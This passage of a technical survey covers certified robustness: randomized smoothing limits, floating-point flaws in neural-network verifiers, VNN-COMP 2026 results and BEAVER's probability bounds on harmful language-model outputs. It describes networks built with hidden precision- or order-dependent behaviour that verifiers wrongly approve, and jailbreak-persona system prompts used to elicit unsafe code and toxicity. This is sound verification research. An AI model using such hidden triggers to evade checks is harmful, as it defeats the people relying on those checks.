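If an attacker raises each of an image's d colour values by ε, their sum rises by dε. Independent noise with standard deviation σ in each value partly cancels out, so the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of only σ√d. A base classifier that uses the sum will detect the change unless σ√d is at least comparable to dε, which means that σ has to be at least comparable to ε√d.

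Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, prove a version of this result for any noise distribution, including noise that is not independent between pixels. (ℓ∞ means a limit on each value separately.) If the same noise must protect every possible base classifier, its variance must grow in proportion to d for at least 99% of the values. They conclude that Gaussian noise, with the radius divided by √d, is almost optimal.

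"Almost" leaves out a constant factor that matters at realistic sizes. By the theorem, certifying 8/255 on ImageNet whenever the leading class is more than 50 percentage points ahead of the next requires typical noise of at least 0.61 per value. Gaussian noise would need σ = 18. The theorem therefore does not rule out a noise distribution about 30 times smaller than the Gaussian one, although nobody has found one.

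*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) proves a tighter limit, but for fewer kinds of noise. It assumes that each colour value receives independent noise from the same symmetric distribution. For a family that includes Gaussian, Laplacian and uniform noise, its formula limits the certifiable change to each colour value to about 4.1/255 at σ = 0.5, when all 100,000 noisy copies agree and p is 0.99993. Gaussian noise achieves 1.25/255. Uniform noise has a separate, much lower limit of about 0.003/255, because its noisy copies fill a box with sharp edges, and shifting the box slightly along all 150,528 dimensions leaves almost no overlap with the original.

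The broadest result, from *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020), is that the per-pixel radius shrinks as 1/√d even when the noise can depend on the image in any way. This assumes that the certificate uses only the probabilities of the labels, and that the noise leaves any two images at distance 1 or more distinguishable to some base classifier.

Yang and colleagues describe the second assumption as very mild. For per-pixel distance, however, it applies even to two images that differ in only one colour value, which is 0 in one and 1 in the other. An image classifier does not need to tell such images apart, and noise that hides the difference may leave the subject of the photograph easy to recognise.

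### Why resolution alone does not decide the matter

The theorems require more noise for larger images, but larger images can tolerate more noise. Cohen and colleagues point this out for Euclidean distance, and it applies to per-pixel changes too.

If each pixel of a picture becomes a 2 × 2 block of identical pixels, the number of values d quadruples, so √d doubles. A base classifier can average each block before classifying, which halves the noise, so it performs as well with 2σ on the large picture as with σ on the small one. The certified Euclidean radius R therefore doubles, and R/√d stays the same.

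Blum and colleagues warn that the necessary noise will eventually dominate the useful information in an image. It does so in a single pixel, but a classifier can combine many pixels. The per-pixel guarantee shrinks only if the noise a classifier can tolerate grows more slowly than √d. How fast that tolerance grows depends on how much of the extra detail repeats what the neighbouring pixels already show.

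Yang and colleagues mention a method that collects more information about the base classifier than its label probabilities, but it is 100 times slower. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) instead adds noise in a space with fewer dimensions. The classifier discards directions in which natural images hardly vary, so an attacker can't use them.

### Larger base classifiers and faster certificates

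Because the proof assumes nothing about f, developers can replace the base classifier with a much stronger one and keep the same certificate. One popular approach uses two networks together as f. A diffusion model, which is trained to remove noise, processes each noisy copy, and an ordinary classifier then labels the result.

*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) applies this idea to ImageNet with σ between 1 and 2, using BEiT-large, a classifier that gets 88.6% of unchanged validation images right. The tests covered 250 images. Certification takes much more computing than with the classifier alone, because every noisy copy has to go through both the denoiser and the classifier. According to *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), denoising errors can change the images enough to reduce accuracy at larger radii. Retraining the classifier on such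 images raised certified accuracy at radius 1.25 from 89.8% to 92.0% on MNIST, a collection of small handwritten digits.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation. It approximates the network near each image by a linear function and calculates how noise passes through it. The paper reports nearly tenfold faster certification on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, along with higher certified accuracy. But a linear approximation can miss a region where the network behaves differently, so a certificate based on it is as strong as one based on sampling alone only if it also bounds the approximation error.

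### Does high dimension make counterexamples unavoidable?

Another set of results, from 2018, raises the more basic problem that every classifier may unavoidably have counterexamples close to most images. If so, local robustness is false for most images, and no method could certify it.

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studies an artificial task in which a network has to determine whether a point in 500 dimensions lies on a sphere of radius 1 or on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3. After training on 50 million points, a ReLU network made no errors on 20 million test points. A directed search still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

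This happens because nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, wherever the equator is drawn. A network's errors are as far as possible from everything else when they form a round cap at one pole. In 500 dimensions, a cap with 1% of the surface reaches down to about 0.1 above the equator, so the average point is at most about 0.1 from an error. Reducing the error rate to one in ten million raises that limit to only about 0.23.

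The theorem does not show that errors are inevitable, because it assumes a network that already makes some. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network, well suited to the task, that separated the spheres perfectly.

The same geometry applies to the noisy copies used in smoothing. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) explains that, for Gaussian noise and a given error rate, the errors are farthest from the other points when they all lie beyond a flat boundary. If the base classifier f gives the wrong answer on 1% of the noisy copies of an image at σ = 0.5, then at least half of the copies lie within 1.16 of an error, although the noise has moved a typical copy by about 194. The smoothed classifier's radius for p = 0.99 is also 1.16. The smoothed classifier can therefore be provably stable within that radius even though many noisy copies are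 close to errors of the base classifier.

### The assumption about images

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, extended the argument from spheres to images. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of all possible images. A random image from that class is either misclassified or within Euclidean distance ε of a counterexample, with probability at least

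1 − U·exp(−2πε²)/(2πε).

U is the class's highest density relative to an even spread over all possible images. If the class were spread evenly, U would be 1, and at least 99.97% of its images would be misclassified or have a counterexample within distance 1. But images drawn evenly from that space look like television static. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so each class fills only a tiny part of the space and U is enormous.

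Suppose an ImageNet class fills a fraction 1/2^150528 of the space, which is roughly what happens if each colour value can use only half its range once the others are known. The formula then gives no guarantee until ε is about 129, a third of the distance from a black picture to a white one. The formula is also weak for per-pixel changes, giving a negative probability at 8/255 per value even for U = 1.

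Shafahi and colleagues argue that the number of dimensions is not the main cause of vulnerability to attack. They enlarged MNIST digits to 56 × 56 pixels, so that each had 3,136 values, close to the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 photograph. The photographs were still far easier to attack, whether or not the classifier had been trained to resist attacks, probably because they vary in more complicated ways.

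*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that adversarial examples exist for image networks with random weights. Training changes the weights, so the result does not carry over directly to trained classifiers.

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) prove in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class, apart from a few exceptional images, occupies a very small volume. If every class does so and the classes lie far enough apart, a robust classifier does exist. They suggest that photographs may meet these conditions, because human vision copes well with small changes to natural images. Their proof does not provide a general way to train such a classifier.

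The word "concentrated" has two meanings here. Pal and colleagues use it for data that fill a tiny volume, which makes robustness possible. In the papers on unavoidable counterexamples, it describes a distribution where any set with a noticeable share of the images lies close to nearly all the others, which makes robustness impossible.

### What measurements on real images show

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues tested the second kind of concentration on real pictures in *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019). They searched for a set of images that a classifier could get wrong while putting as few other images as possible within reach of an attack. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, they found a set containing about 14% of the images, and about 29% were either in the set or close enough for an attack to reach it. A network trained to resist attacks misclassified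 a similar share of unaltered images, 12.7%, but attacks succeeded on 53%. Concentration therefore could not explain the gap between 29% and 53%.

For handwritten digits, the two numbers were much closer, at 8.3% and 10.7% for changes of up to 0.3 per value. *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (2020) used artificial images modelled on MNIST and ImageNet and also found a large gap between the theoretical limit on robustness and the robustness of trained networks.

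Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) widened the gap with a better search in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*. For classifiers that get at least 5% of CIFAR-10 images wrong, Mahloujifar and colleagues had found that concentration allows robustness at 8/255 on about 82% of images. Prescott and colleagues raised this figure to more than 93%.

These numbers do not show that a classifier with 93% robustness exists, because both searches looked for a convenient set of errors and ignored the pictures' labels, such as cat or truck. A real classifier has to separate the classes, and some pictures are ambiguous. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) finds that the labels are essential to estimating the true limit, which may therefore be well below 93%.

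## Verified networks on real hardware, when the proof describes a different computation

Reluplex, CROWN and their successors prove theorems about a network that computes with exact real numbers. Computers run an approximation of that network in *floating-point arithmetic*, which stores each value in a fixed number of binary digits and rounds the result of each operation. A correct proof about the exact network may therefore not hold for the deployed program.

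The common 32-bit format keeps 24 significant binary digits. It can store every whole number up to 2^24, or 16,777,216, but just above that only the even ones. Suppose a program adds 2^24, 1 and −2^24, whose true sum is 1:

- (2^24 + 1) − 2^24 gives 0, because the format has no 16,777,217 and the first addition rounds back to 16,777,216.
- (2^24 − 2^24) + 1 gives 1.

The 64-bit format gets both sums right, but it fails in the same way at 2^53.

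A unit in a neural network may add up thousands of products. The order of the additions depends on the processor, the software library and the number of images the program handles at once. On parallel hardware, the order can change between two runs of the same program. A different order usually changes only the last few digits of the sum, so the difference matters only when a margin is very close to zero or when someone has chosen the weights to magnify it.

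### Images that a verifier wrongly approved

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, went looking for margins close to zero. They trained classifiers for MNIST and CIFAR-10 to resist attacks and checked them with MIPVerify, a complete verifier. MIPVerify writes the on/off state of each ReLU as a variable that must be 0 or 1, and a commercial optimiser does the rest. The search had three steps:

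1. Take an image that MIPVerify certifies and darken it until the certificate only just holds. Reducing the brightness by another ten-millionth would lose it.
2. Use MIPVerify to find the image in the surrounding ball with the smallest margin, which is now almost zero.
3. Change small patches of that image at random, by at most two ten-millionths per value and without leaving the ball, until the real program gives a different label.

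In "Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error", Jia and Rinard tried five ways of computing a convolution in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and found wrongly certified images for each. They also built a network, choosing its weights themselves, for which the verifier CROWN gave a wrong result.

Better training would not remove such images. The smallest margin in the ball changes continuously as the image changes, so it must come arbitrarily close to zero somewhere between a robust image and one with another label. Jia and Rinard prove that this happens in every continuous classifier that is robust at some input and does not give all inputs the same label.

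But these images were hand-picked to lie on the edge, and ordinary photographs seldom do. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) measured how much this matters, using an existing certifier that computes in exact arithmetic and has a machine-checked proof of correctness. For three ordinary networks, it found false certificates only at distances between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. A directed search through ordinary 8-bit images found none at the distances people certify in practice.

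Murray then altered the weights so that rounding errors grew about a millionfold. The MNIST network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before, and the certifier still issued certificates for 9,549 of 10,000, but 24 of those certificates were false at the standard distance. The altered Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks had 204 and 370 false certificates, or 2.5% and 7.9% of those issued. These are minimum figures, since the search can miss counterexamples. Rounding is therefore a small worry for a company that trained its own network, but a larger one for a company that relies on a verifier to vet a network downloaded from a stranger.

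### Theoretical and practical soundness

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish two properties that are usually both called "soundness". A verifier is *theoretically sound* if its bounds always contain the network's output in exact real arithmetic. It is *practically sound* if its bounds contain every output the deployed program can produce, with whatever order of operations and precision the machine uses.

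Running the verifier in exact arithmetic does not help, because it would give a more exact answer about the real-number network, not the network in use.

Many verifiers already allow for their own rounding errors. In interval arithmetic, they round the lower end of each range down and the upper end up, so the range always contains the true value. But the range may not contain the value a device outputs, as the three-number sum shows. A verifier that computes (2^24 − 2^24) + 1 never has to round, so it returns [1, 1], which contains the true sum of 1. A device that computes (2^24 + 1) − 2^24 instead outputs 0, which is outside that range.

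If the verifier also uses the device's order, 2^24 + 1 becomes the range [2^24, 2^24 + 2], and subtracting 2^24 leaves [0, 2], which contains both the true sum and the device's answer. Szász and colleagues prove more generally that interval arithmetic is practically sound if it follows the device's order and precision. They also prove that if a device may use any order, there are always inputs and a verifier order for which the range misses a possible output. CROWN has the same problem because its last step evaluates a linear formula with interval arithmetic in its own order.

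### Networks that change their behaviour with the machine

To test real verifiers, Szász and colleagues built versions of a small MNIST classifier with an added component whose output depends on the precision or order of the additions. In some computing environments, this component changes nearly every label, and accuracy falls from 98.11% to 0.11%. For one version, accuracy fell by this much when PyTorch processed images one at a time instead of ten at a time on the same graphics processor.

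They ran eight verifiers in ten configurations on 100 test images. A verifier passed only if it refused to certify any of them.

| What triggers the hidden behaviour | Test environments that triggered it | Configurations that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | The precision it was built for | 0 of 10 |
| Order, easy to detect | 5 of 8 | 10 of 10 |
| Order, harder | 1 of 8 | 4 of 10 |
| Order, hardest | 0 of 8 | 0 of 10 |

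DeepPoly, DeepZ, RefinePoly and RefineZono passed on the harder network. MIPVerify, MN-BaB, GCP-CROWN and all three configurations of β-CROWN failed. β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN are both part of α,β-CROWN. Szász and colleagues attribute the four passes to luck, since those tools may use wider ranges or happen to add numbers in a different order.

The last row is open to dispute. None of the eight environments triggered the hidden behaviour, so a verifier that approved this network was right about every machine in the experiment. Szász and colleagues reply that it is hard to list every order of operations a complex environment might use, so a verifier should account for all of them. That demand is reasonable when the weights come from an adversary, but stricter than the user needs for a fixed device whose order of operations is known.

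### What practical soundness costs

Ten numbers can be added in more than 34 million ways, even counting a + b and b + a as the same. To find the exact range of possible outputs, a verifier would need the orders that give the smallest and the largest result. Simple rules such as "largest first" do not always find them. Szász and colleagues suspect that the problem is NP-hard, because a closely related one is, but they have not proved it. They expect verifiers that are sound in practice to need strong assumptions about the machine, such as a fixed and known order of addition. Another option is to build the network with fixed-point numbers, whose rounding errors are easier to bound.

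A verifier does not need the exact range, though, only one that is certain to be wide enough, and numerical analysts have long known how to compute one. When a program adds n numbers in the 32-bit format, in any order, the error is at most about (n − 1) × 2⁻²⁴ times the sum of their absolute values. For 2^24, 1 and −2^24, whose exact sum is 1, the error is at most about 4, so the output lies between −3 and 5. This range is loose, but it holds for every order and takes one pass to compute.

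Murray builds a certificate on this kind of bound. The method starts from a *Lipschitz constant* L, a limit on how fast the margin between two classes can change as the input moves. In real arithmetic, an image with margin m is robust within distance ε if m > Lε. The deployed network has no Lipschitz constant, since rounding can shift its output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray therefore keeps the constant of the real-number network and requires

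m − Lε − E₁ − E₂ > 0.

E₁ bounds the rounding error in the margin at the original image, and E₂ bounds it at every other image in the ball. With m = 2, L = 5 and ε = 0.3, the real-number check passes by 0.5. If E₁ and E₂ were both 0.01, it would still pass by 0.48 and the certificate would hold, but if both were 0.3, their sum would exceed 0.5 and the certificate would fail.

The program computes both limits layer by layer. Each layer magnifies the error it receives and adds some of its own. The program also checks that no number grows too large for the format. Before deployment, a developer can tighten the limits by running the same network in 64-bit arithmetic and measuring how much the two runs differ.

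The table shows certified accuracy for 32-bit networks, where ε is a Euclidean distance. HIGGS is a particle physics dataset, and the EMNIST tasks use handwritten characters in 62 and 47 classes.

| Task | ε | Ignoring rounding | Allowing for rounding | With 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |
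| HIGGS | 0.1 | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |

The loss is large on CIFAR-10 because rounding takes up much more of the available margin than it does for handwritten characters. The bounds on rounding error grow with the overall size of the input, and CIFAR-10 images have many more values. The distance to certify is also smaller. The network's size does not explain the loss, because the 62-class EMNIST network has the same architecture and loses less than one point.

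The smallest of these networks has 216,000 parameters, and the widest has about 4.2 million. Certification takes 2 to 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop. The certifier rejected every false certificate that Murray had found, but it also certified nothing on the networks with altered weights. In 64-bit arithmetic, the method loses no certificates by allowing for rounding. In 16-bit arithmetic, it certifies nothing, which is a serious limit because developers commonly run large networks in 16-bit formats.

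Other methods that allow for the network's rounding are more limited. ERAN, the toolkit that includes DeepPoly, has a 32-bit mode that certifies 90% of MNIST images in Murray's tests but at most 0.02% of images on the other four tasks, even though it had to cover a smaller set of changes. FMIPVerify adapts MIPVerify's mixed-integer approach to floating-point networks, but its published tests use images shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels and networks about a tenth the size of Murray's.

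One can also translate the network into C code and give it to a verifier for ordinary software, which already models floating-point arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* tried this on 912 problems, with networks of up to 170,000 parameters. The verifier ESBMC settled 162 correctly and made no mistakes, but ran out of time or memory on the remaining 750. Another verifier, CBMC, settled 371 correctly and got 121 wrong. Supplying code for the mathematical functions that the networks call reduced CBMC's errors to 25, but ESBMC then made three.

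### Who checks the verifier

Verifiers also go wrong for reasons that have nothing to do with rounding. In the regular track of VNN-COMP 2026, eight of the 13 tools returned verdicts that the organisers counted as wrong or unsupported:

| Tool | Wrong or unsupported verdicts | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks, with 661 on sentence classifiers |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on sentence classifiers, 8 on SoundnessBench |
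| nnenum | 58 | 54 on sentence classifiers, 4 elsewhere |
| SuperSimple | 14 | Logic puzzles |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on slanted digits, 3 on aircraft networks |
| SobolBox | 2 | Generated images |
| CORA | 1 | Logic puzzles |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

The count includes any claim of a counterexample that came without a valid one, so a high number does not necessarily mean false proofs. Agate's developer traced invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that writes them out. The results fit this explanation, since the sentence benchmark has 662 properties with known counterexamples and Agate lost points on 661 queries. It was probably right that the properties were false but wrote the counterexamples out incorrectly. The penalty is 150 points, compared with 10 points earned for a correct answer.

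A tool can make the opposite error without being penalized. SobolBox samples a network's inputs, searches for the largest and smallest outputs, and reports "proved" if none of them breaks the property. Its developer describes these verdicts as high-confidence but unsound. Because no other tool produced a counterexample, the competition still credited SobolBox with proving 204 properties that it had not proved, although all of them may well be true.

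Rounding makes even counterexamples hard to judge. Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample that didn't quite violate the specification, as long as it came within a small tolerance. Suppose the property is y < 3 and the network's true maximum is 2.99995. One tool could correctly prove the property while another submitted the input with y = 2.99995 as a violation, and the competition would count both as right.

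Ladner and colleagues describe stricter rules for 2026. A counterexample's input must now lie exactly inside the input set, and the organisers run it through a fixed version of a standard program. If the output breaks the property exactly, the counterexample counts as correct and overrules any tool that reported a proof. If the output comes within 0.0001 of breaking it, the tool that submitted the counterexample gets full points, but other tools lose none. Two contradictory answers can therefore both score in borderline cases. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference program also rounds, so its output may differ from that of the network the verifiers analyse.

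### Planted counterexamples and a verifier written by AI

SoundnessBench is the competition's most direct test for false proofs because it contains planted counterexamples. The 2026 version has 60 queries about two networks. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 45 of them, and five tools each proved 14. PyRAT found only seven counterexamples and CORA found none, but both made no claim about the queries they could not settle, as a sound verifier should, and neither received a penalty. NeuralSAT found 13 and received eight penalties. The α,β-CROWN team designed the benchmark, and their tool's only penalty in the competition came from it.

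Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built the runner-up, Vibecheck, with Claude Code, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8. It received no penalties. The tool combines most of the known techniques with its own branch-and-bound program for graphics processors. On SoundnessBench it found 39 counterexamples and proved 14 properties, which gave it the top score. Anyone can check its 1,161 counterexamples across the regular track, but an error in one of its 1,947 proofs would show up only if another tool found a counterexample. People and AI systems that build on the same published methods could also repeat the same mistakes.

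Developers can look for such mistakes by running the network on sample inputs and checking that every intermediate value falls inside the range the verifier computed. A value outside its range exposes a bug. ACT includes this kind of check but still received ten penalties.

### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier could instead produce a proof that a much smaller program can check. If that program accepts the proof, bugs in the verifier no longer matter.

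The first worked example used the network y = |x₁ + x₂|, with both inputs between −1 and 1, and the property y ≤ 3. The proof assumes y > 3 and derives a contradiction in each case of the split. When x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, y equals x₁ + x₂. Adding the inequalities x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≤ 1 gives y ≤ 2, which contradicts y > 3. The other case works the same way with the signs reversed. The checker only has to confirm that the two cases cover every input and that the sums are right.

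This works for any ReLU network, because each case that needs no more splitting is a set of linear inequalities. By Farkas' lemma, if such a set has no solution, some weighted sum of the inequalities gives a contradiction, such as 0 ≥ 1. The verifier records these weights, and the checker uses them to compute the sum.

The overhead depends mainly on the number of cases. Reluplex made about 37,000 splits per aircraft network for property 1. Each network has roughly 13,000 connections, so checking that many cases would take around half a billion multiplications, which a laptop can manage. Image classifiers are harder to check. A proof that recorded every α-CROWN slope would need more than 350 gigabytes for a million subproblems, based on the rate at which the slopes filled memory for Vorobyov and Ilyushin's small digit classifier. A checker could recompute the slopes, but that would repeat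 much of the verifier's work.

NeuralSAT's developers have published a method for generating and checking proofs, and other groups have produced them too.

Another approach is to prove the verifier itself correct once and for all, as with the exact-arithmetic certifier that Murray tested. Exact arithmetic is slow, so for CIFAR-10 that certifier needs tens of hours of calculation before it can certify the first image, while Murray's version takes 19.5 seconds using 64-bit arithmetic with tracked rounding errors. Murray wrote the machine-checked proofs of the theory with help from Claude Code and ChatGPT, and audited the definitions, assumptions and main theorems. The certifier that ran the experiments is about 2,000 lines of Python and has no machine-checked proof. The bound on rounding error holds for additions in any order, but the machine-checked proof covers only one fixed order.

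The exact-arithmetic certifier had a correct proof and made no rounding errors of its own, yet it issued false certificates for networks running in 32-bit arithmetic. A proof that a verifier outputs for checking would have the same problem unless its starting inequalities allow for the device's rounding.

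## Language models, and which prompts a proof can cover

Every guarantee so far has covered inputs that can change by a small amount, such as a pixel's brightness or an aircraft's speed. A language model takes *tokens* as input, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and tokens have no natural scale on which one is slightly different from another. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are 50,257^20, or about 10^94, possible prompts of 20 tokens.

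Nobody can test every possible prompt. A proof that covers only the prompts within a small distance of a given one doesn't help much, because changing a single token may preserve the meaning of a sentence or reverse it, as when "now" becomes "not". A useful proof would cover the set of prompts that mean the same as the given one. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond Red-Teaming* that nobody has yet found such a set that a verifier can handle. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) lists a complete definition of robustness for text among the field's open problems.

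The property is even harder to write down than the input set. "No harmful answer" has no exact meaning for a language model, unlike "no strong turn" for an aircraft network, because the harm in a paragraph about chemistry depends on what it enables the reader to do. Researchers therefore substitute an automatic check, such as a program that scores text for toxicity. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) point out in *BEAVER* that every evaluation of harm relies on such a check, and that a guarantee can only be as good as the check it uses.

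Finally, a language model computes a probability for each possible next token, and a program draws one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In exact arithmetic, the softmax formula never gives a token a probability of zero, so every possible response has some chance of appearing, including every harmful one. The property "this model never gives a harmful response" is therefore false for any model that samples from its full vocabulary. A useful property has to limit the probability of a harmful response instead.

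### How BEAVER bounds a probability

Given a model, one prompt and an automatic check, the verifier BEAVER computes lower and upper bounds on the probability that the model's response passes the check.

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. BEAVER keeps the responses it has explored in a tree. The tree starts from the empty response, and each branch adds one token. The search repeats two steps:

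1. Pick the unresolved response with the highest probability, whether partial or complete.
2. If it is complete, run the check on it. If it is partial, run the model once to get the probability of every possible next token, and add a branch for each.

The lower bound is the total probability of the responses that have passed. The upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of those that have failed.

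Suppose a prompt asks for someone's email address, and the check fails any response that contains a real one. To keep the tree small, count each word or address as one token:

| Partial response expanded | Its probability | Chance that it ends there | Passed so far | Failed so far | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| "Sorry" | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 to 1 |
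| "Unknown" | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.65 to 1 |
| The address | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.65 to 0.85 |

After four runs of the model, responses with a total probability of 0.65 have passed and responses with a total of 0.15 have failed. The remaining 0.20 belongs to longer responses and other first words, which may pass or fail, so the true probability of passing must lie between 0.65 and 0.85. The bounds are valid after every step, so the user can stop at any time.

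Expanding the most likely partial response first works well because a continuation can't be more likely than the partial response it extends. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no method that expands one partial response at a time can resolve everything above a chosen probability ε in fewer runs.

The number of runs is also limited, because partial responses of the same length are mutually exclusive, so fewer than 1/ε of them can each have a probability above ε. With ε = 0.001 and a maximum of 32 tokens, BEAVER needs at most 32,000 runs, although there are more than 10^150 possible responses. In practice, 2,500 runs were enough for most prompts.

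Random sampling uses the same computing power less efficiently. Each sample requires a run of the model for every token in the response, and a response that has already come up adds no information. In the example above, 45% of samples would be "Sorry".

### What BEAVER found on models of up to 70 billion parameters

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models whose weights are public. They used three checks:

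- In the privacy task, a response fails if it contains one of 3,294 email addresses from the archive of Enron, a bankrupt energy company.
- In the code task, it fails if it matches a rule for insecure C or C++ code.
- In the toxicity task, it fails if a classifier called Detoxify gives any part of it, read from the beginning, a toxicity score of 0.5 or more.

Each task had 300 prompts, which combined ordinary test requests with system prompts designed to make the model misbehave. Wadhwa and colleagues called a prompt risky if the probability that the response passes was below 0.9, and safe otherwise. If the bounds on that probability lay on both sides of 0.9, the prompt was left unclassified.

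| Model | Insecure code: risky / safe / open | Toxicity: risky / safe / open |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

On toxicity, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling method with the same budget. Each prompt took about two minutes, and only the largest model needed a second graphics processor. Like randomized smoothing for image classifiers, BEAVER runs the model without analysing its weights, so it can handle networks this large. Its probabilities include the rounding of the machine that computed them, so they apply to the real network rather than an idealised one, though another machine might give slightly different numbers.

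These results are much stronger than sampling can give, but a model still counts as safe on a prompt even if up to 10% of its responses fail the check. On the code task, BEAVER did not settle between 40% and 54% of the prompts. Each unresolved response is unlikely, but their combined probability can be large. For Qwen3-4B on toxicity, the average lower and upper bounds were 0.684 and 0.908.

For the code results, Wadhwa and colleagues also assume that once a partial response breaks one of their rules, no later text can repair the violation. BEAVER saves time by rejecting a response as soon as it breaks a rule, which is valid only if this assumption holds.

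The responses were limited to 16 tokens for the privacy task and 32 for the others. Length matters because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a response of 32 tokens has a probability of about 3%, but one of 500 tokens has a probability of about 10⁻²³. No complete response of that length would have a probability close to ε = 0.001, so the lower bound would stay close to zero. BEAVER could still prove that a prompt is risky if the failures occur in the first few words, but it could hardly ever prove that a prompt is safe.

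Wadhwa and colleagues also used BEAVER on two reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers often judge such a model's safety by reading this reasoning. For each sampled piece of reasoning, BEAVER bounded the probability that the answer following it would pass the check. On the code task, when the code drafted in the reasoning passed the check, the answer was still certifiably risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other. On the toxicity task, a decision to refuse was a much more reliable sign of a safe answer, with risky answers following in only 5.8% and 3.0% of cases.

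### From one prompt to a distribution of prompts

A BEAVER certificate covers one prompt. To estimate the share of risky prompts in a larger collection, Wadhwa and colleagues verified 300 prompts drawn from it at random and applied a standard statistical formula. For every model, at least 42% of the prompts in the privacy collection are risky, with 95% confidence. The paper's introduction gives this figure for all three tasks, but the detailed results are lower for the other two, such as at least 14% on toxicity for Qwen3-4B.

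This step extends the claim to untested prompts, but without certainty. The bounds for each tested prompt are still proved, while the claim about the whole collection could be wrong if the sample was unrepresentative. The claim also doesn't identify which untested prompts are risky. It applies only to that collection, which Wadhwa and colleagues built from a set list of jailbreak personas and instructions, so it doesn't cover new kinds of prompts that an attacker might write.

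The published figures are lower limits on risk because they count every open prompt as not risky. Counting the open prompts as risky gives an upper limit. For Qwen3-4B on toxicity, 158 of the 300 prompts then count as risky, and the same formula gives an upper limit of about 58%. The true share of risky prompts could therefore be anywhere from 14% to 58%. Most of that range comes from the open prompts, and a larger sample would not narrow that part.

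### Perturbations smaller than a change of word

Another group of methods analyses the weights. A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which can change by small amounts. A verifier can therefore put a ball around the embeddings of one prompt, as it does around the pixels of an image.

A verifier must also handle attention, the part of a transformer that lets each token draw on information from others. An attention head computes a score for each token by multiplying two lists of numbers, a query and a key. Such products also helped make the vision transformers hard to verify. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) reuse the methods for ReLU networks. If x and y both lie between 0 and 1, their product is at most x and also at most y. Earlier verifiers used only one such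 bound, which can be very loose. At x = 1 and y = 0, the bound x allows a product of 1, though the true product is 0. The smaller of the two bounds is much tighter, and it equals x − ReLU(x − y), so a verifier can relax it like any other ReLU. Liu, Zhang and Zhao tested the method on ten small models that classify the sentiment of a text, including TinyBERT.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues went up to GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), they asked whether the likeliest next token stays the same for every set of embeddings within a distance ε of a prompt's own:

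| Distance ε | Certified for GPT-2 | Not broken by an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 98% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 92% | 96% |
| 0.002 | 40% | 90% |

Each figure comes from 50 prompts, and each certificate took about 22 seconds. On BERT-tiny, a sentiment classifier with 4.4 million parameters, the certified share was between 95% and 98%.

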